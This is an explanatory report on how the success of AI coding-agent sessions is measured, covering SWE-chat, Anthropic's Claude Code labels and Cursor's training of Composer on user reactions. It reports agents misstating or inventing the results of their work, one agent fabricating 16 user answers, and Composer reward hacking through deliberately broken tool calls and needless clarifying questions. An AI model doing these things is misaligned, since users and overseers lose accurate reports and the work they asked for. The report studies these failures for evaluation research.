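
A rule that treated any pushback as failure would fail most long sessions. If each follow-up had an independent 50 percent chance of being pushback, a session with four follow-ups would have a 94 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.5⁴). Pushback probably clusters in difficult sessions, which would make the real share lower, but the rule would still penalize agents for long conversations that ended well.

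The definition of pushback also includes changes of mind. One example in the classifier's instructions is a user who decides on second thought to skip the tests, which counts as a correction although the agent did nothing wrong. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat* is the expert nitpicker, for whom pushback is a normal way of working.

Pushback rates also differ by task. Users pushed back on 74 percent of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps. This may be because anyone can see a button in the wrong place, while an incorrect tax calculation for discounted orders can go unnoticed for weeks. If so, a label based on pushback would penalise agents most for the errors that are easiest to see.

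Pushback can still be a sign of trouble, especially when the user repeats the same correction. In one session that scored 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it several times. Repeated corrections on one point are probably better evidence of failure than the total number of objections.

A measurement database at Stanford nevertheless uses pushback to score every response in *SWE-chat* as a success or failure. A response gets 0 if the user's next message pushed back and 1 ("accepted") otherwise. This score is a reasonable record of whether users objected, but it doesn't measure whether the work was correct.

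Pushback may be more useful as a guide to what an agent should avoid. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions and had new agents redo the work. They told one agent to repeat actions the real user had objected to, such as committing all staged changes without asking which to include, and another to avoid them. The second agent won 66.3 percent of the comparisons, where 50 percent would be chance.

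Part of that advantage comes from the scoring. The researchers multiplied the share of goals met by (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1), so an agent that draws fewer objections scores higher even if it meets the same goals. If the real user sent five messages after the opening request and the simulated one sent three, the multiplier is 6/4, or 1.5. The result therefore shows that avoiding these actions saves users effort, improves the work, or both.

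Predicting what a particular user will say is harder. The simulated replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested. The simulation also assumes that users accepted everything they didn't object to, so it can't reveal errors they missed.

### What surviving code shows

Code survival is useful because it depends on what users did with the work. Before committing, users deleted about 30 percent of the lines that agents wrote, and agents overwrote about 8 percent themselves. The share of lines that survived was 59.4 percent, or 65.4 percent excluding lines that agents replaced. These figures cover only sessions in which the agent wrote some of the committed code and which the researchers could match clearly to a commit. Only 47.7 percent of all sessions had a clear match.

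A deleted line could reappear elsewhere in a different form, which would make the code look less useful than it was. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing similar in the commit in 92 cases. But discarded code hasn't necessarily failed, because a developer may delete code after it has served its purpose, such as a script used only to find a bug.

Code that survives is not necessarily good. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65.0 percent of its output survived, compared with 55.9 percent when the human and the agent both contributed. *SWE-chat* acknowledges that the agent may have written better code in the vibe coding sessions, or that the users may have looked at it less carefully.

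Security scans give some support to the second explanation. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in collaborative ones. Not all of the findings are serious, since a third of those in the whole dataset came from one rule about how projects refer to outside build scripts. Even so, the kind of session with the highest code survival also had the most security findings. This is a problem for anyone who treats survival as a measure of quality, including Cursor, which rewards its agent in training when the agent's edits persist.

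Survival rates are also hard to compare over time. The rate was 44.3 percent in the April release, but that release covered only 205 projects, and 85 percent of its sessions came from Claude Code. The increase to 59.4 percent could reflect better agents, a different group of users or both.

### Correcting for unrecorded sessions

The average success score in *SWE-chat* is 73.2. Since developers who abandon the agent's work often leave no record, the true average is probably lower. The researchers calculated how much lower it would be if some share *a* of all sessions were missing and every missing session deserved a score of zero:

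corrected mean = (1 − *a*) × 73.2

The last column below applies the same calculation to the share of sessions that scored at least 50.

| Share of all sessions abandoned and unrecorded | Mean score | Sessions scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 65.9 | 78.8% |
| 20% | 58.6 | 70.0% |
| 30% | 51.2 | 61.3% |

These are scenarios rather than estimates, because nobody knows how many sessions are missing. A score of zero is also too harsh for some of the missing sessions, because a developer might ask how the checkout code works, get a good answer and have nothing to commit.

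The correction can't fix wrong scores for sessions in the dataset. The judge's instructions give heavy weight to how a session ends. The score falls if the user silently disengages after an unresolved error and rises if the user moves on to the next task, and a commit is a strong sign of success. These rules should catch many users who gave up, but they work badly for the developer who believed the false report, because she commits the code and moves on. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Code require harder evidence of success.

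### False reports that users caught

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied problems between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, and the rest from developers who published their sessions with a tool called SpecStory. They counted a problem, which they call misalignment, only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation.

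GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the problems, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of them because the evidence didn't support the claim. In some of these cases, the model had criticised the agent for something the developer never complained about. This left 16,118 problems. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent genuine.

The three most common problems were that the agent violated an explicit instruction (38.33 percent of episodes), misread what the developer wanted (26.95 percent), and misstated the status of its own work (22.58 percent). An episode can have more than one problem.

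In one example, a developer asked an agent to recheck whether a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was functionally complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column. If the developer had closed the session before trying the feature, the log would have ended with the agent's report of success, and the study would not have counted a problem.

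This limitation affects self-reporting more than most categories. A developer who says "don't commit yet" can see at once if the agent commits anyway, but she has to check the work to discover a false report. The 22.58 percent is therefore the share of noticed problems that involved a false report, and it is a poor measure of how many false reports users believed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those problems. False reports could still have become less frequent. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share with a false report rose from 20 to 25 percent, noticed false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

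The increase in share is also uncertain. It is statistically significant across all sessions, but not when Tang and colleagues analyze code-editor agents and terminal agents separately. Terminal agents had a higher share of inaccurate reports and made up more of the later data, so the shift toward them could account for some of the increase.

### A closed session is not a closed problem

For 90.67 percent of the episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone resolved the problem. Some of these problems may still have been solved, because a developer may find that a fix works and leave without confirming it, or repair the code herself outside the conversation. In 91.49 percent of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. It corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99 percent.

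Tang and colleagues also compared consecutive sessions in the same project. The chance of a noticed problem in the next session was 0.336 after a session without one and 0.519 after a session with one, which is about 54 percent higher.

This pattern would appear even if every problem ended with its session, because some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more. But each type of problem was more likely than chance to be followed by another of the same type. This tendency was strongest for faulty commands, such as those written for the wrong operating system, which suggests that some causes persisted.

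Either way, a company whose observation window closes with the session would miss useful evidence.

### Checking reports that nobody challenged

Users might miss some false reports, and finding those requires checking reports regardless of how users reacted. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using a random sample of SWE-chat sessions. They compared one report from each session with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's actions. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels.

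Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained more than one. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when the necessary records were missing. They also didn't count a claim merely because the agent had not tested it. The report on the sales tax bug would therefore count only if the code or other records showed that discounted orders still failed.

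An agent can complete a task and still report it inaccurately. One agent created four to-do items but said that the total had risen from six to 14, when it was ten. In a more serious case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request that the user wanted updated was unchanged. The tests did pass, but they couldn't show whether the changes had reached the pull request.

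The researchers also studied 339 claims that the agent admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them, using cases that Tang and colleagues had found. In 69.3 percent of these claims, the agent overstated its success. That share may not apply to claims nobody challenged, since users probably notice a feature that doesn't work more often than a dubious technical explanation.

After challenging a report, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with the problem, with a median of three. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions. A false report can therefore add several complaints to the log, but only if the user catches it, so an agent's pushback rate could fall if its false reports became harder to notice.

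Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector used the common patterns of false reporting from their earlier analysis, but not the user's reaction to each report. The researchers tested it on the dataset those patterns came from, so it may do less well on private company code.

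### Why estimates of false reporting differ

*SWE-chat* cites a much lower figure from Transluce, an AI research lab, which found severe overselling of success in 1.8 percent of the dataset's sessions. Transluce judges whether a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better checked than it was. A language model lists the agent's claims and looks for evidence of each in the transcript. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it, or if the agent says something works without having checked. It doesn't count if the agent told the user about the gap or couldn't easily have given an accurate report.

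The 1.8 percent includes only severe cases, in which the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Claims that the agent had some basis for don't count. A second model also generates arguments against each severe finding and can overturn it.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. The agent invented an answer to each, saved these as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user, who had never seen any questions, was confused.

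| Source | Share | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Problems that a user raised | The agent misstated the status of its work |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim |
| Transluce | 1.8% | Sessions | Severe overselling |

The first figure is more than twelve times Transluce's, but its denominator leaves out most sessions without complaints. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18 percent of sessions contained a false report that the user caught, and fewer if some sessions had more than one. Transluce counts sessions whether or not the user objected, but it leaves out ordinary exaggerations and honest mistakes. An honest but wrong report that the sales tax bug is fixed could therefore count in either of the other two studies but not in Transluce's 1.8 percent.

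None of these figures measures how often sessions are falsely labelled successful. To measure that, a company would have to check whether the code from sessions it had labelled successful did what the user asked. Checking the agent's report against its records would find some errors, but a bug in discounted orders might appear only when someone places one.

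## Claude Code: how Anthropic labels a session as a success

Anthropic can study the coding sessions that *SWE-chat* misses, in which a developer gives up and commits nothing. It has labelled Claude Code sessions in two ways. Claude Code flags certain words in users' prompts, and a transcript judge (a language model that reads a session's record) labels whether the user got what they wanted.

### Flags for swearing and "keep going"

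The flags became public on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code by including an internal debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Rakutko's *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions* compared the leaked code with the program that users install and described its telemetry, the event records that a product automatically sends to its maker. Each prompt produced an event with two yes-or-no flags, one for swearing or complaint and one for requests to continue. The event did not include the prompt's text by default.

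The program set these flags by searching each prompt for fixed phrases, without using a language model. The complaint list included "wtf", "awful", "so frustrating" and "this sucks". The other list was "continue", "keep going" and "go on". Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, told Scientific American (*WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, 2026) that such a search costs almost nothing, whereas checking every prompt with a language model would be expensive.

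Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained the complaint flag in a public reply to another developer. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes him calling it "one of the signals" Anthropic uses to judge whether people are having a good experience. The company plots it on a dashboard, in a chart named after a swear word. His reply didn't cover the other flag. Rakutko, who builds tracking systems, takes frequent requests to continue as a sign that the model stops too early.

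Both lists are easy to test because *ai-agent 0.88.0*, a software library on docs.rs, reproduces them in another programming language. These invented prompts show what its rules would miss and what they would catch wrongly:

| Prompt | Flag | What the user means |
|---|---|---|
| "This still charges discounted orders twice" | None | The fix failed |
| "This is a terrible fix" | None | The fix is bad |
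| "WTF, that worked first time" | Complaint | The user is pleased |
| "Tidy up the awful spacing on the checkout page" | Complaint | The old page is ugly |
| "Continue with the tests" | None | Carry on |
| "The banner should go on the homepage" | Keep going | A new request |
| "Don't keep going with this approach" | Keep going | Stop |

The second prompt doesn't match because the complaint list includes "awful" and "horrible" on their own but "terrible" only after a swear word. The fifth doesn't match because "continue" counts only when it is the whole prompt. The complaint list is also only in English, so it misses Spanish swear words.

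Even a correct match can be ambiguous. A user may type "continue" because the agent stopped halfway through a simple job, or because it sensibly asked for approval before deleting a database table. The flag would count against the more careful agent if Anthropic interpreted it as Rakutko does.

These mistakes matter less on a chart than for a single session. Kim describes the complaint flag as a measure of product health, which shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. If the share of misread prompts stays about the same, a jump in complaints after an update is still a useful warning.

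The comparison is less reliable if people start using the product for different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. If people swear more while debugging, that shift could have lowered the rate of flagged prompts without any improvement in the agent.

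Neither flag records how a session ended. The developer with the sales tax bug would trigger neither of them, whether she had a working fix, gave up or believed a false report. Rakutko found that the program also sent a summary when a session closed. It listed the session's cost, its duration and the number of lines added and removed, but not whether the task had succeeded.

When Anthropic's own employees showed signs of frustration, the program also prompted them to share the transcript. Rakutko found that this feature did nothing for users outside the company.

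### Session summaries

Claude Code can also produce a more detailed assessment, but only when the user runs the `/insights` command. Anthropic's documentation says the command analyses recent sessions on the user's computer and writes a report on what the user works on, points of friction such as misunderstood requests or buggy code, and ways to use the tool better. Each run covers up to 200 sessions that it hasn't analysed before. Anthropic's *Commands* page also lists features to try among the report's contents.

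According to Rakutko's reading of the code, the report draws on a summary of each session, in which a language model records the user's goal, their apparent satisfaction, the type of friction and how helpful the agent was. The model also rates the outcome on five levels, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". Rakutko found no event that would send these summaries to Anthropic as telemetry, and the program stored them on the user's machine. However, the model runs through the user's normal provider, so the session text leaves the machine for analysis.

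The command skips very short sessions. This saves money, but it could also leave out sessions where a user sends one request, sees a useless answer and closes the window.

A user who writes on rentierdigital.xyz got a satisfaction rate of 83 percent from the command and thought it was probably too low. Some of his sessions had ended because he was stuck, but he had ended others on purpose, after spotting an error early, so he could start again in a clean session. He says the report counted both as friction.

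Anthropic recommends some habits that can make a successful session look like a failure. To reduce costs, it advises users to press Escape as soon as the agent heads in the wrong direction, and to clear the conversation before starting unrelated work. A user who follows this advice will interrupt the agent more often and have more short sessions. Many labelling systems treat interruptions as a sign of trouble, but here they can be a sign that the user knows the tool well.

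Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now get a similar analysis of a whole team. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a test version in which Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts from up to 28 days. The report shows what sessions produced and what got in the way. It also gives the number and cost of sessions that produced nothing usable. Such a session can still be useful, because an engineer may spend an hour learning that an idea won't work. Anthropic says companies should not use the reports to evaluate individual employees.

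### Judged and verified success

Anthropic's most careful definition of success comes from the June 2026 study that found the fall in debugging. The study examined who benefits from coding agents and whether they need a background in programming. The researchers analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent, from about 235,000 people. They excluded automated use and use through other companies' code editors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

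The labels come from three classifiers, each of which is a set of instructions to the model:

1. The first reads the full transcript and decides whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed in what they set out to do, or had no clear goal. Anthropic calls a verdict of "succeeded" **judged success**.
2. The second looks for evidence of success, such as passing tests, a commit or pull request that matches the work, or the user's own confirmation. It scores this evidence from "no signal" through "weak signal" (1) to "multiple hard signals" (5).
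3. The third scores the evidence that something went wrong, such as errors, failed tests, retries or pushback from the user.

**Verified success** requires a verdict of "succeeded" and at least one verifiable sign of success. The study's success rates exclude the 7.7 percent of sessions with no clear goal.

Keeping evidence of trouble separate from the verdict is sensible because it allows both a user's objections and the success that followed them to be recorded. The Stanford database of SWE-chat responses can't do this.

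The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. The researchers compared users who did the same kind of work, on the same subject, in the same month, where the work had a similar estimated value. They also accounted for whether the user worked in a software-related occupation.

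| | Novices | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |

The reported success rate therefore depends more on the choice of measure than on the user's expertise. The same transcripts can give novices a success rate of 15 percent under one measure and 77 percent under another.

Some of the 62-point difference for novices is unfinished work, because verified success excludes partial successes as well as tasks completed without proof.

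Tasks that produce no tests or commits explain little of the difference between the rates of verified success and at least partial success. About 14 percent of all sessions were for planning or exploring, and another 13 percent produced analysis or prose. But even in sessions that changed at least one line of code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and at least partial success 89 percent of the time.

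The true share of solved tasks could be below the lower figure or above the higher one, because verdicts of verified success and of failure can both be wrong. For example, a user might make the agent's last suggestion work after closing a session that was judged a failure.

### Testing the success labels

The sales tax bug shows why hard evidence doesn't prove that a session succeeded. The transcript is the same in all three versions, so a judge that reads only the transcript has no basis for labeling them differently. Passing tests are one form of hard evidence, so the judge would probably label all three sessions verified successes, and two of those labels would be wrong.

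The requirement does help in other cases. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a bug but never runs a test, and the developer leaves. A generous judge may mark the session as a success based on the report alone, but the session would not count as verified without a test, a commit or the developer's confirmation.

The developer's confirmation can also be wrong. If she believes the false report and writes "Great, thanks", her thanks count as evidence of success, although she knows only what the agent told her. Anthropic says that verification rests partly on such explicit confirmation, and that this may be why people in management had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for.

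This could also affect the comparison between novices and experts. The model rates expertise partly by what the user asks the agent to verify, and passing tests are hard evidence of success. If two users get equally good fixes and only one asks for a test run, that user is more likely to receive both a high expertise rating and a verified success.

Some of the advantage of expertise must therefore come from how Anthropic measures success, but probably not all. Even on the looser measure, which doesn't require tests or commits, 23 percent of novices' sessions failed outright, compared with 8 to 9 percent for users rated intermediate or above. However, the same model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

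The failure score has the opposite weakness, because good practice can raise it. A careful developer may ask for a test that reproduces the tax bug before the agent changes anything. That test should fail at first, which shows that it can detect the bug. Retries are also ambiguous, since an agent may solve a hard problem after several attempts.

Anthropic says that a session "hit trouble" when its failure score is above 3. Most of these sessions still reached at least partial success, including 80 to 81 percent of those by users rated intermediate or above and 60 percent of those by novices. If the judge's verdicts are roughly right, a company that labelled every troubled session a failure would be wrong most of the time. Verified success was much rarer after trouble, at 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts.

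### What Anthropic counts as abandonment

Anthropic counts a session as abandoned if it hit trouble, the judge decided it had failed, and it produced no lines of code. The definition doesn't refer to the user leaving. Under this definition, novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for users at the other levels of expertise. Anthropic concludes that the least experienced users are more likely to give up when struggling.

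The definition matches the everyday meaning of abandonment in some cases but not in others. These are the likely labels for five invented sessions:

| What happens | Likely label | Did the user give up? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps misunderstanding the request and writes nothing, and the user leaves | Abandoned | Yes |
| The agent writes 200 lines that don't work, and the user leaves after several complaints | Failed, but not abandoned | Yes |
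| The user gets one useless answer and leaves at once | Possibly failed, but not abandoned without signs of trouble | Yes |
| The agent can't connect to a database after several attempts, and the user asks a colleague for access and returns the next day | Abandoned | No |
| The agent reports a false success, and the user believes it | Success | No |

The second case is common, according to the study's figures. Novices reached at least partial success in 60 percent of their troubled sessions, so 40 percent failed. Only 19 percent of the troubled sessions count as abandoned, so slightly more than half of the failures left some code. Among users rated intermediate or above, about 20 percent of troubled sessions failed and 5 to 7 percent count as abandoned, so roughly two thirds or more of the failures left code.

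Novices therefore failed about twice as often as experts after running into trouble, but their abandonment rate was about three times as high. Part of that larger difference may arise because the agent does more work for experts. A novice's prompt typically set off five actions and about 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert's failed session is thus more likely to contain some code, and a single line of code is enough to keep a session from counting as abandoned.

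Novices and experts also get into trouble with different tasks. Anthropic estimates that the work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices'. Experts may be getting stuck on hard problems and novices on routine ones. The researchers controlled for estimated value when comparing the two groups, but they describe their estimates as coarse.

The rates are still useful as a measure of the share of troubled sessions that failed without producing code. They are weaker evidence of how many people gave up. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to know whether the same person returned to the task later, perhaps in a new session or with another tool.

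### How Anthropic checked its judges

The researchers compared some of the model's labels with telemetry, which records whether each session added or deleted code. More than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes in the telemetry. This is good evidence that the model can classify the kind of work a session involved, but not that it can assess whether the work was correct, because a broken fix also changes lines of code.

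Anthropic says more generally that its classifiers follow the telemetry "in expected directions" and agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. A majority is a modest standard. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement with a known outcome, because both models read the same transcript and a false report in it can mislead both. Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT conversations had the same problem.

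Human review would be a more independent check, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. A typical session has about four prompts, and the agent writes an average of 2,400 words after each one, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 words as well as the code. SWE-chat includes human review of only 100 sessions.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not ask users whether they got what they wanted or see what happened after a session, so they don't know whether anyone used the code or threw it away. A developer could commit a fix, which counts as hard evidence, and remove it a week later when customers complain. The study also excludes automated sessions, which make up a substantial share of all Claude Code use and have no user present to object when something goes wrong.

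With the owners' permission, Anthropic could check the projects behind some verified successes a month later to see whether the code was still there and whether anyone had reported the same bug again.

### Whether the labels are used in training

Anthropic presents the June study as research on how people use Claude Code and what this could mean for jobs, and doesn't describe judged or verified success as a reward for training its models. Cherny mentions only a dashboard when describing the complaint flag, and Kim found that the flag did not change how the model responded to the user.

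Under its data policy, Anthropic trains new models on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code sessions, when the user's privacy setting allows it. It doesn't train its generative models on business customers' code or prompts unless they choose to provide them for that purpose. Anthropic also doesn't train on ratings from the survey that asks how Claude is doing, or on transcripts that users share after answering it. The policy doesn't specify which signals, if any, Anthropic uses to judge whether a session it trains on was a good example.

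A company can also change how it uses a signal after collection begins. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that how a company uses such a prediction is a separate question from how simple it is. Many errors are acceptable in a swearing flag that only feeds a chart, but the same errors would matter more if the flag helped to choose training examples. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, already uses user reactions as training rewards.

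## Cursor's Composer: training a coding agent on user reactions

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent can run on other companies' models or on Composer, which Cursor trained itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on the reactions of the developers who use it. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and "real-time" means the rewards come from live sessions.

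SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build but keeps the software that runs the agent.

Composer learns most of its skills in simulated coding sessions, where it earns rewards for correct code. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and live sessions avoid simulating either. But Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live sessions can't replace the simulations, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

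### Accepted suggestions and timeouts

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a smaller model that suggests code while a developer types. The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the developer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

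0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real formula also includes the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both changes are relative, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

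Developers often ignore a suggestion without rejecting it, so a company needs a rule for when ignoring one counts as a rejection. Cursor hasn't published its rule, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) includes one. RLinf, which makes software for reinforcement learning, built a version of the Tab method on an open-source coding plug-in. The plug-in reports a rejection if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

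A suggestion counts as rejected if the developer hasn't accepted it after ten seconds, even if they are still reading it or have stopped to answer the phone. Ten seconds is enough to judge a closing bracket but perhaps not a 15-line function that calculates sales tax, so a model trained on this label could learn to prefer short suggestions. Fin's customer service rule treats silence the opposite way, counting 24 hours of it after an answer as a success.

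RLinf didn't have enough real users to test its rule, so it used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 to score suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size. DeepSeek seems to have provided the training rewards as well as the test scores, so the small model may partly have learned to match DeepSeek's scoring rather than to make better suggestions. The experiment doesn't show whether ten seconds without a key press is a good label.

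### The five-hour cycle

A reaction to an agent is harder to record than a press of the Tab key, because the developer may reply, edit the code herself or do nothing. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle with these steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to developers who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. The editor records how developers respond to the agent's work and sends the records to Cursor.
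3. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make responses that earned high rewards more likely.
5. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, meaning things it does worse than the old one. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks based on real sessions by Cursor's own engineers.
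6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. Most sessions are still short enough for Composer to get feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. In a simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare its good attempts with its bad ones. A real developer sees only one attempt, so if she complains, the agent may have done badly, or the task may have been so hard that any attempt would have disappointed her.

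### Why the data must come from the current model

Data is "on-policy" if the model in training is the same one that produced it. The Tab team explains why this matters with the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward:

direction = average of [reward × ∇ log π(response | situation)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives a particular response in a particular situation, and ∇ shows how changing each weight would affect the logarithm of that probability. A positive reward moves the weights in a direction that makes the response more likely, and a negative reward does the opposite. The formula gives the right direction only if the average is over responses from the current model, and after an update the old responses are from a previous version.

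Suppose developers complain that Composer's explanations are too long, and one round of training shortens them. If Cursor trains on the same complaints again, the explanations will become even shorter, although developers haven't yet reacted to the new length and may already find it too short. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

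The need for fresh data limits how long Cursor can wait for a reaction. If the developer with the sales tax bug comes back 16 hours later to complain, Cursor could have released three newer versions by then, so her complaint would be about an outdated model. Cursor hasn't said whether it uses such late reactions. Waiting for them would make the data less on-policy, unless Cursor also slowed the cycle.

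### Results for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report these changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 60 percent of edits persisted before, the new figure would be 61.4 percent with a relative increase and 62.3 percent with an increase in percentage points.

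Cursor also keeps the reward formula secret. Cassano declined to describe Composer 2's reward signal in the interview with Sequoia Capital, saying only that real-time RL uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced.

In the post, Jackson and colleagues report edit persistence and dissatisfied follow-ups as test results, but don't explicitly say that they are also rewards. They probably are in some form, because the rewards come from users' responses and partly from the agent's edits. If so, the A/B tests mainly show that training improved the behaviour it rewarded. This is an achievement with such noisy data, but a count of bugs found a month later would be better evidence that the code improved. Cursor was already using similar measures in November 2025, when it reported that a new search feature increased code retention and reduced dissatisfied requests.

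The shorter wait could also have influenced the other two results, because speed may affect how users react to the same answer. At Fin, slower replies received slightly more positive feedback. Developers might instead complain less because they waited less.

### Two reward hacks that exploited missing labels

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer earned a higher reward without doing better work. In both, it avoided the task in a way that the reward system did not penalize.

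The first involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained one, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task, the average reward for a genuine attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call removes the example from training, so it brings no penalty.

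Discarded examples don't train the model directly, so the habit probably developed indirectly. Each failed attempt with valid calls made such attempts less likely on similar tasks. This made other responses more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt earns a higher average reward as long as it has any chance of success.

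In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

Some questions are useful, and the agent with the sales tax bug should perhaps have asked whether the fix had to cover discounted orders. But Cursor's original reward wouldn't have penalised it for also asking which file to change, whether to add a test and whether to start. Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive to ask questions never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. It hasn't published the new function.

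Tab's example reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but there it is intended to let the model hold back. A zero is reasonable only if doing nothing is acceptable to the user. A developer who sees no Tab suggestion just keeps typing, but one who asked an agent for a bug fix and got a fourth question has wasted time.

Cursor could correct both hacks using its existing records, which included the broken calls and the responses without edits. But if the agent makes a false report and the developer believes it, the records may contain no evidence of the problem.

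### What the two user signals can miss

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measures user reactions when it tests changes to the software around the model. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They don't say how long the intervals are.

For the other, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat the user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a pasted stack trace (a program's record of where an error occurred) as a reliable sign of failure. Google's researchers had their classifier ignore pasted errors. Cursor's interpretation is more plausible when the error appears straight after an edit, but the developer may instead be asking for help with an old bug.

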